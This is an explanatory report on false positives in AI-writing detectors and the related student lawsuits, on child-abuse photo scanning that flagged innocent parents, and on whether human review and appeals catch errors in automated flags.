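OpenAI's own detector was no better. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that the detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and that OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

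Turnitin launched its detector in the same year. The company said the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents when it counted only those scored above 20% AI, and that a check on 800,000 older pieces of writing had confirmed this, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). It admitted that it could not rule out false positives completely. Turnitin has also claimed that its detector shows no statistically significant bias against English language learners, although it did find a significant difference for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026).

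### What newer tests found

Liang's figures no longer describe the leading detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and on matching passages by four AI models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did less well. The fourth detector, an open-source program trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title (2025).

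In mid-2026 Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages by published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught nearly everything that newer AI models wrote from a simple prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts.

Professional authors don't write like students, so a study of university applicants is more useful here. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five short essays. Three of the six admissions rounds came before anyone could have used ChatGPT in practice. Both detectors can label an essay "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also reports how confident it is. The table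 gives the range of false positive rates over those three rounds.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The choice of threshold affects the number of wrongful flags more than the choice of detector. A university that treated a "mixed" result as a sign of cheating would wrongly flag many times more people than one that acted only on a confident "AI" result.

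In the worst round, Pangram's errors were only slightly concentrated on the same applicants. They would have fallen repeatedly on the same people if some honest students simply wrote like machines. Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed" in that round. If its errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one such label, and 11.9% actually did. That is reassuring, but five essays that one person wrote for a single application can't show what happens over a whole degree.

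By 2025 cheating was so common among these applicants that few flags were likely to be wrong. GPTZero labelled 29.4% of that year's essays "AI" with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about 1 in 100 of those essays were written without AI.

Stray text in a file can change a detector's result. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and the wording of the essay question before running the detectors. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads the whole file, including the question, may not get the accuracy the study reports.

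### Second-language writers, edited prose and autism

Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is good evidence that the bias Liang found isn't inevitable. But people applying to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, so the result may not hold for weaker writers.

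Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free, publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an academic editing company, where one of the researchers works. On documents from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The worst detectors were simple measures of word predictability. A detector that flags every document is useless to a teacher. The researchers used each detector's standard settings, so a better threshold might have helped.

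They also compared each manuscript with the version that a human editor had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. So help from a tutor, which universities often provide, can raise or lower a student's score.

Newby had that kind of help and is autistic, and several autistic writers have said that people or detectors mistake their prose for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums, or 1.7% and 1.2% after the researchers cut the posts to an equal length. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted. Their study makes a bias plausible, but it can't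 show that autism contributed to Newby's score.

None of these studies tested Turnitin, whose detector flagged Newby and the students at Australian Catholic University. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, published by Turnitin's competitor Pangram, cites a Turnitin white paper that gives a false positive rate of 0.51% on academic writing. Pangram puts its own rate at 0.004%. Each company measured its own rate. At those rates, a university that checked 100,000 honest papers a year would wrongly flag about 500 with Turnitin and 4 with Pangram.

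### Polished and disguised text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) imitated a student who writes an essay and then asks a chatbot to improve the wording. They had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, polish 642 abstracts of scholarly articles, and separately had it write a new abstract from each article.

| Abstracts from 2013–15 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
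|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |

Karr and colleagues go too far in concluding that honest students run a higher risk than cheats who disguise their text. They treat AI polishing as a stand-in for help that a university might allow, but their instructions asked the model to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. A university that forbids AI rewriting would consider these flags correct. If the university allows it, a flag on a polished essay doesn't show that the student broke a rule, and adjusting the threshold hardly helps. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of polished abstracts from 2023–25 that were flagged only from 85% to 80%.

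The study also found that Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. I expect much of the gap has a different explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so theological prose doesn't in itself look machine-written. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or disguise it less.

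A student who wants to cheat can use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through Undetectable AI, one such program, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text from a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so a detector's resistance to one humanizer is weak evidence of its resistance to another. *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 study in which paraphrasing raised the share of AI answers that GPTZero missed from 32% to 95%.

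AI models can sometimes evade detectors by imitating an author's style, without special software. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the new pieces, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing.

Some teachers may ask a chatbot whether an essay is AI-written. Karr and colleagues tested a small general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, as a detector, and it wrongly flagged 47% of the abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of them.

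### What a flagged student can show

A student's best evidence is usually a record of the writing, such as notes, drafts, and the version history that many word processors save automatically. Tutors can also describe what they saw. A teacher can ask the student to explain the essay, but this is harder on some students than others. A woman suing the University of Michigan says that her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders make oral confrontations especially distressing.

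Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* recommends version history and programs that record how a document was written, such as Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity. Turnitin therefore offers both a detector that may flag a student and a tool that may help clear them. These records are useful but not conclusive, because a cheat can type out a chatbot's essay by hand and an honest student may have drafted on paper. Keeping them also makes every student prepare a defence in advance. The site's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* concedes that this burden is unfair but advises students to accept it because most could never afford to sue.

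Students often turn to a second detector, as Newby's parents did, but a clean result from one is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. If Pangram's very low false positive rate holds for newspapers, most of those 108 were AI-written. A guilty student who tries a few detectors therefore has a good chance of finding one that labels the work as human.

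The detectors that cleared Newby, from Grammarly and ZeroGPT, have had little testing that would help either side. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* describes choosing both for a study after they correctly sorted five human texts and five ChatGPT texts in a pilot. The researchers rejected GPTZero because in the same pilot it often called human text AI, the opposite of what the larger tests found. Ten texts are too few for choosing a detector, let alone for deciding whether a student cheated.

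Even good evidence about who wrote an essay may not decide a misconduct case, because the panel also has to establish whether the rules allowed what the student did. When a student has copied text, the facts are often plain and the dispute is over how serious the copying was. When the case involves AI, the student and the university may disagree about both the facts and the rules. At the University of Michigan, for instance, colleges set their own policies and each professor decides what AI use is acceptable in a course, so a grammar tool could be allowed in one class and banned in another.

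### What the Adelphi ruling turned on

Newby won his case, but no one established whether Turnitin's score of 100% was right. The ruling of January 28, 2026 contains no finding that he did not use AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that it did. Marber, a New York state judge, annulled the university's decision mainly because of the email in which the professor expressed surprise that the integrity office had not decided for itself.

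In that email the professor also urged Newby to write back and remind the office that he disagreed and that AI had not written his essay. Few accused students will have an email like this, which can be read as withdrawing the accusation or just as telling a student how to appeal.

Marber's other reasons came from Adelphi's own promises. The university argued that only its Code of Academic Integrity applied, but she held that its general Code of Conduct did too. That code gives students an adviser of their choice and a "meaningful opportunity to be heard". A private university that promised less might have won. Other judges also don't have to follow the ruling, because New York's Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court.

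Plagiarism Today explains Newby's success differently. It argues that courts usually defer to universities about what counts as misconduct, but this dispute was over a simple fact, whether he had used AI. That explains why the university's failure to look at evidence mattered so much. But Marber faulted how Adelphi had decided whether Newby used AI and did not decide that question herself, so the case helps students with a procedural complaint more than those whose only complaint is that the detector was wrong.

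The professor had recommended that Newby take a three-hour course on academic integrity. Overturning the finding cost the family more than $100,000, according to EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University*. Adelphi did not have to reimburse them, and Turnitin was not a party to the case. Adelphi said afterwards that it was evaluating the decision, and news reports mention no appeal.

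### Lawsuits against other universities

An anonymous student in Yale's executive business programme sued the university in February 2025, after it suspended him and gave him a failing grade. He said that Yale had used GPTZero to flag his final exam, pressed him to confess and discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025). Isley and colleagues found no bias in the application essays, but that doesn't refute his claim, because they tested a later version of GPTZero on different writing. Their result does mean that he can't rely on Liang's study alone to show that the detector was biased in his case.

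The Michigan case shows that a teacher can produce doubtful evidence without a detector. An instructor in an introductory Great Books course accused a student three times. According to Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, she alleges in her complaint that he gave a chatbot her outline and his feedback on it, then treated the similarity between its essay and hers as proof. If so, the method was badly flawed, because two essays that follow the same outline and advice will resemble each other whoever wrote them. The instructor would have had to run the same test on essays he knew students had written themselves, and show that those were less similar to the chatbot's versions.

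The university found against her on December 10, 2025, put her on probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay. She appealed and also complained of disability discrimination, saying that her conditions give her writing a formal and very consistent style. The university paused the appeal while it looked into that complaint but left the penalties in place, so complaining meant she waited longer under penalties that the appeal might have removed. Her transcript showed "No Record" for the course. She could resubmit the disputed essays, but the instructor who had accused her would grade them.

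She sued in February 2026 as Jane Doe. On July 28 a federal judge, Laurie Michelson, refused to let her proceed anonymously, as Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports. The student, who hopes to become a doctor, argued that winning later could not fully undo the harm of having her name tied to an accusation of cheating and to her mental health. Michelson considered these fears speculative and noted that students who challenge university discipline usually have to use their names. The ruling did not address whether the student had used AI. The decision follows precedent, and open courts have value, but it makes a lawsuit a poor remedy for a student who wants to protect her reputation, since anyone who searches for her name may find the accusation before they find the outcome.

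Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, sued in January 2025 over an accusation of AI use and sought more than $1.3 million, Plagiarism Today reports. Newby, by contrast, mainly sought a clean record. American courts tend to leave academic judgements to universities unless the university followed an unfair process, broke a contract or discriminated. This is probably why the Yale and Michigan students both allege unfair procedures and discrimination, rather than just factual mistakes.

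Newby's family paid lawyers to ask what evidence had persuaded the university. In England and Wales, the student ombudsman can ask the same question at no charge to the student.

### Whether to switch detectors off

Vanderbilt University has disabled Turnitin's AI detector, according to Quetext, which sells a competing plagiarism checker. Mount Royal University tells its staff to avoid such tools, and Newsday reports that a growing number of colleges have banned them. These institutions worry mainly that students will be wrongly accused and will find it hard to answer the accusation. A lower false positive rate would only partly address those concerns.

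Other universities keep the detectors but follow the vendors' advice not to rely on them alone. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the company's software should be "one, but not the only, tool" for teachers. Under most institutional guidelines, a score alone does not prove misconduct, according to a researcher quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. He would treat a score above 60% as one key indicator among several.

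This advice is sound, but universities may adopt it as policy without following it in practice, as Australian Catholic University seems to have done. Elsewhere, the further evidence may be only the teacher's impression that the essay sounds wrong.

Isley and colleagues tested how well people can identify AI-written essays by impression. They gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. In random pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, the officers' ratings would rank the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero had classed as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. If GPTZero was right, teachers who acted on similarly accurate impressions would accuse far more honest students than a detector would.

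People still suspect AI writing when no detector is used. The programme in the study did not screen applications with a detector, yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants without them. In the experiment, officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. An honest applicant whose essay sounds like a chatbot's may therefore lose marks too. Because nobody accuses that applicant, they have nothing to answer or appeal, whereas someone wrongly flagged by a detector at least has a flag to dispute.

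Honest students also have an interest in the university catching cheats. In 2025, 56% of the applicants in the study submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently classed as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Newsday cites a survey in which 73% of professors said they had dealt with integrity problems involving students' AI use. This argument for detectors is weaker if students use humanizers to disguise AI text, because detectors may then catch only careless cheats. But the applicants' essays suggest that many people don't disguise AI text, at least when they don't expect anyone to check.

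I think the case for keeping a good detector is stronger than its critics allow, provided that a flag leads to a conversation and a review of the drafts, and that no penalty takes effect until someone has considered the student's evidence. Acting only on confident "AI" labels would avoid most of the false positives in the table. It would also miss more cheating, which is acceptable when the alternative is a mark on an honest student's record.

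Universities can check a vendor's error rate themselves. Many have years of essays written before ChatGPT and, with proper privacy safeguards, could run a detector on a sample and count the flags, with separate counts for second-language students and students with disabilities. This would not show how the detector treats essays that students have polished with permitted tools. To learn that, a university could ask volunteers to write essays under supervision, using the tools its rules allow, and count how many of them it would have accused.

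## What happens when photo scanning reports an innocent parent?

US law requires a platform to report any photo it concludes shows child sexual abuse, so a mistake can lead police to search the user's messages and location history. In 2021 Google reported two fathers who had photographed their sick sons for a doctor. The police cleared both men, but Google never gave them their accounts back. Scanning also leads police to children who are being abused, and that justifies investigating some innocent people. It is much harder to justify keeping an account closed after an investigation has cleared its owner.

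### How scanners recognise abuse images

Most of the abuse images that platforms find are copies of known ones, which software recognises by short codes called hashes. The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), a report on the scanning of private messages, names the main programs. One of them, MD5, produces a completely different code if anything in the file changes. A match almost certainly means the files are identical, but an offender can avoid detection by resizing the picture. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, gives similar pictures similar codes and accepts near matches, so it catches slightly altered copies but carries a small risk of wrongly matching two unrelated pictures.

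Platforms get their lists of hashes from child protection organisations. Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that Google checks every listed hash itself before using it, and that about 90% of the imagery it reports matches known material.

Matching cannot find a child whose abuse nobody has identified yet. In 2018 Google introduced a classifier to look for new images. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that Google trained it on possibly illegal images from users' accounts and on harmless ones, so it would learn to ignore babies in the bath and children running through sprinklers.

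The classifier scores a picture by what is visible in it. Suppose a father photographs his son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and an abuser takes a nearly identical photo to trade with other abusers. The photos differ mainly in who took them, why, and who received them, so the classifier has to give them nearly the same score, and no threshold can separate the two men. A human reviewer who sees only the picture has the same problem. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the newspaper that it is hard to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the photographer's intentions.

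Abuse images are also extremely rare among the images platforms scan. In 2024 Microsoft identified about 26,000 among 9.6 billion items worldwide, or one in 370,000. The true base rate is probably higher, since that count leaves out images Microsoft failed to recognise. At one in 370,000, a classifier that caught 90% of abuse images and wrongly flagged one innocent image in 100,000 would produce about four wrong flags for every correct one. Google relies on human reviewers to remove such errors, and says specialists check every new image before the company reports it.

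### From a platform to the police

US law requires platforms to report apparent abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. The law also largely protects them from lawsuits over those reports. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that serves as the national clearing house. A report may contain the image and information that identifies the user and the child. NCMEC can pass it to police in the US or abroad, who decide whether to investigate. Police need a warrant or other legal authority to get more of the user's data from Google.

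In 2021 NCMEC received 29.3 million reports, about 80,000 a day. Most of them contained images that had circulated for years, so its 40 analysts concentrated on new images, which may show a child who is still in danger. That is a sensible priority, but a parent's medical photo is also new, so it moves towards the front of the queue.

### Two fathers

On a Friday night in February 2021, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. The New York Times identifies him only as Mark. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment the next morning. Mark's wife sent the photos from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos.

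Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including the record of his son's first years. Google also provided his phone service, so he lost his number too. Without his number or email, he could not receive security codes for many of his other accounts. He had once worked on software for removing videos that users had complained about. He knew that people often check such decisions, and he expected his explanation to settle the matter. Google rejected his appeal a few days later and gave no reason.

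Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to reach Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned that he had been a suspect when a letter arrived in December, ten months after the photos. He sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success.

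In Houston, a father whom the newspaper calls Cassio had taken similar photos for a pediatrician and sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. He was buying a house when Google closed his account, and his mortgage broker grew suspicious when he asked to switch to a different email address. That autumn, a Houston detective called him in. The detective quickly cleared Cassio after seeing his messages with the pediatrician, but Cassio did not get his account back either.

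NCMEC reported that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That total included both boys, so using it to measure the system's success would count some of its mistakes as successes.

### Google's reply

The reporter who saw Mark's photos thought the decision to flag them was understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google stood by its decisions even after the police had cleared both men. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. They had also found a video in his account, made six months earlier, that showed a naked woman in bed with a small child. Mark could not recall it, but guessed he had filmed his wife and son one morning.

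The video gave Google more reason for suspicion than the photos alone, but the police had access to everything Google had and found no abuse. The remark about redness also shows the limits of judging a photo by its contents. Google had consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but a child can need a doctor for swelling without redness, and the photos did not show that a nurse had asked for them.

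A customer support representative told Cassio that he had broken the chat service's rule against exploiting children, even though the police had ruled out that he had exploited a child. A company may forbid things that the criminal law allows, but that does not explain his ban.

Google told Gizmodo (*Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*) that it reinstates accounts when it has made an error. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, suspects that companies find it easier to drop flagged customers than to work out which photos of children are appropriate. The incentives support this view, since Google loses one customer when it wrongly closes an account, whereas an abuser it lets back could badly harm a child and the company's reputation. Mark asked a lawyer about suing and decided that it was "probably not worth $7,000".

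### The new appeals process

In October 2022, two months after the newspaper's report, Jasper promised that Google would let users support an appeal with documents from independent professionals or the police. Hill (2022) reported the change that December in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). Google still removes and reports whatever it considers exploitative.

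The change came too late for the fathers. Neither recovered his account, though one retrieved some of his data from the police, according to the blog post *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. A mother in Colorado did recover hers. Google had closed it after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked, and it took her weeks to find out why. According to Hill's account, quoted in the blog post *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), Google refused to reconsider in August 2022 and restored the account only after The New York Times raised the case. She had waited four months, and Google did not tell her that the account was working again.

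Google's policy now allows it to show a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the whole account, depending on how serious the violation is. Google considers at most two appeals, and users can add information to the second.

Despite these changes, Google banned Mark Russo, an app developer, in 2025. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo had uploaded a collection of AI training data to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Academic papers cited the collection, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. Russo reported it to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he could not use his accounts for months.

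Google apparently identified the files in Russo's case correctly, so a more accurate scanner would have flagged them too and would not have helped him. Google was also right to act on the files, since other researchers were downloading the collection. Its mistake was to treat possession as proof that Russo knew what he had, and then to take months to deal with evidence that he did not.

### What the published error rates count

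Platforms report very few errors in matching. On Google's messaging services in the EU in 2024, human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that matching had flagged, or 0.54%. Yubo, a social app, reports that its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged as new abuse images or grooming (approaching a child online for sexual purposes), down from 20% the year before. The companies count errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that new material is harder to judge than known material.

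These figures measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. Mark's case would not count as an error, because the reviewers agreed with the software. Meta calculates its rate differently, dividing the items and accounts it restored by all the items it acted on, which gave 0.12% for 2024. That method counts only mistakes that users successfully appealed.

The companies also told the European Commission how appeals ended on their messaging services in the EU.

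| Platform and year | Appeals | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 9% |
| Meta, 2023 | About 254,500 | About 11,600 | 5% |
| Meta, 2024 | About 76,900 | About 1,800 | 2% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | About 50 | 4% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Google found abuse material in messages from 503 accounts in 2024 and restored 19 accounts. That ratio, nearly 4%, is about seven times Google's published error rate. The two counts may not cover the same accounts, and an appeal can succeed for reasons other than an error by Google, such as a hacker having sent the images. Still, the gap suggests that human reviewers miss a fair number of errors.

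Few of Meta's users win their appeals, but this does not show the other bans were correct. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals do not let users submit evidence or a detailed explanation, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. The finding concerned Meta's moderation in general. Such a system would especially disadvantage a parent in Mark's position, because all the evidence that clears him is outside the photo.

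### How many reports the police can use

Reports are increasing quickly at some companies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. The number of suspects is smaller, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image and sends more when it has further information about a serious case.

Germany publishes unusually informative figures on what happens to such reports. Its federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint government press release (BMI, BKA and UBSKM 2025). The BKA still gets more than 500 reports a day. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, and the opposition politician Donata Vogtschmidt both describe the irrelevant half as false reports.

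Many reports that lead to no criminal case may still be correct flags. Platforms report what appears to violate US law, and German law may permit some of it, so a flag can be correct even though the user committed no crime in Germany. Sweden gave the European Commission a similar explanation, and added that a single police case may combine several reports about one user. Danish police opened 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports in 2024, but some of the other reports may have been duplicates or lacked enough evidence to pursue, so they did not necessarily all concern innocent people. Ireland told the Commission the total number of reports, 13,334, but not how many led to a case.

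A report that police class as relevant can also concern an innocent person. If Russo had lived in Germany, the police could have classed a report about his files as relevant because the images were illegal. The German figures therefore don't measure how many people platforms wrongly flag. That number could be large even if it is a small share of all reports. If 1% of Germany's 99,375 irrelevant reports in 2024 were about someone like Mark, that would be about 1,000 reports in one year.

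Irrelevant reports also take up investigators' time, whether or not they are false positives. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the volume already overwhelms BKA staff, and that the BKA passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities from the year's 205,000 reports. Some of the difference between the two figures must come from combining reports about the same person.

The BKA has itself sent out unchecked accusations. In 2025 it told Flokinet, a web hosting company, to remove two videos as criminal child abuse material. Meister (2026) found in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that one showed the composer Hans Zimmer working on a film score and the other was a song by an opera singer. The BKA had automatically collected every link it found on criminal websites, including links to legal videos. Flokinet pointed out the error within two hours, but the BKA didn't withdraw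 its request until later that week, after journalists asked about it.

### Children whom scanning helped to find

Google describes four investigations that began with its reports. In one, a known abuse image led police to a person who was abusing children in their care and letting others abuse them, and three children were rescued. In another, police caught a medical professional who had abused patients. In a third, a person who had paid others to film the abuse of several dozen boys was convicted of producing abuse images, and the boys were protected. The fourth began with pictures taken in a classroom, some of them new to Google, and led police to two children.

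Google chose these examples, and they do not show how many reports it takes to find one child. But a platform that looked only for known images would miss cases like the classroom one. Evidence from Germany also suggests that the reports help police. In Bundestag (2025), a parliamentary paper, members questioning the government state that a considerable part of the cases police solve already depends on NCMEC's reports. The head of the BKA says 75% of leads identify a suspect.

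Because child abuse is so serious, it can be right to investigate even when guilt is fairly unlikely. The police investigation of Mark was intrusive, but it reached the correct conclusion. Google's ban was worse in one respect, because it continued after the police had found that no child needed protection. Police can be wrong too, so Google might fairly refuse to host the disputed images again, but it could still have returned his emails, contacts and other photos.

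Parents can also avoid taking such pictures. Suzanne Haney, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse, praised Google's efforts and advised parents not to photograph their children's genitals even when a doctor asks, partly so that children don't get used to being photographed that way. If parents must take the photos, she said, they should keep them out of the cloud and delete them immediately. This advice is prudent but would have been hard to follow during the pandemic, when Mark's clinic was seeing his son by video. Following it may also lead to a worse diagnosis for the child, which no platform counts among the harms of scanning.

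### The EU's scanning law

EU law generally forbids companies from monitoring private messages without users' consent. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception for companies that choose to scan for child abuse. The European Parliament voted against extending it in March 2026, and it lapsed on April 3. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning and relied on other legal grounds.

The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically. They fell only slightly after the exception lapsed, and the BKA could not link the decline to the lapse. Meister takes this as proof that the exception was unnecessary. The small decline shows that reports could continue without the exception, but not whether companies had a secure right to keep scanning or what would have happened if they had stopped.

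In July the EU restored the exception until April 3, 2028, this time excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that member states completed their vote on July 23. The exception applies to services such as messaging and webmail. It does not settle whether a company may scan photos that a phone copies to the cloud, as Google did when it flagged Mark.

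Governments and the Parliament are still negotiating a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable from November 18. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known and new images and for grooming. The Parliament wants searches to cover only known images, target specific users and require prior approval. Its version would prevent most mistakes like the one Google made with the fathers, since a new family photo is not a known image and its owner is not a suspect. It would also stop companies from using classifiers on messages to find children nobody has identified.

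Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but Ireland, which is chairing the talks among governments, has proposed dropping their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's own devices before encrypting them. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety is at risk unless negotiators agree "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). On December 2, 2026, negotiators still had no deal, and they were due to meet again on December 8. If they fail to agree, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary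 exception until April 2028.

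## Do human review and appeals protect the wrongly flagged?

Operators often defend automated flags by saying that a person makes the final decision. Reviewers do catch some mistakes, mainly when they have information that the system lacked. When they see little besides the flag, they may accept wrong flags as readily as correct ones. Appeals correct some of the mistakes that reviewers miss, but only for people who appeal, and often after the penalty has begun.

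In a typical version of this defence, a public register of algorithms states that Avola, a tool for deciding who is eligible for benefits, makes no decisions automatically and that caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that seems objective, and their managers may encourage them to see it that way.

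### Experiments with reviewers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

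Reviewers may not miss every kind of error. Discrimination is especially hard to see in a single file, because rejecting one woman for a loan may look reasonable until someone compares her with similar men. But a caseworker reviewing benefit claims also sees one file at a time, and would find it just as hard to spot a rule that wrongly flags people with irregular work.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an older study of an American child abuse hotline, is more encouraging. The hotline's software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment, they could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

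Judges vary a great deal in how they respond to algorithms' recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a tool for assessing defendants before trial, 70% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they deferred too much, because they would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway and may have been wrong in the other 30%. The review also cites one study in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, and another in which a convict's race helped predict when judges would depart from sentencing advice.

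Reviewers can also accept advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. In earlier experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants did not generally defer to an algorithm, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Human review will not remove a system's bias if the reviewer shares it.

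Critics had argued much of this before the recent experiments. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argued that people defer too much to automated systems (automation bias) and usually pick the wrong cases when they do depart from the advice. The hotline staff show that this is not inevitable. But a more recent finding by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), supports Green. In their experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

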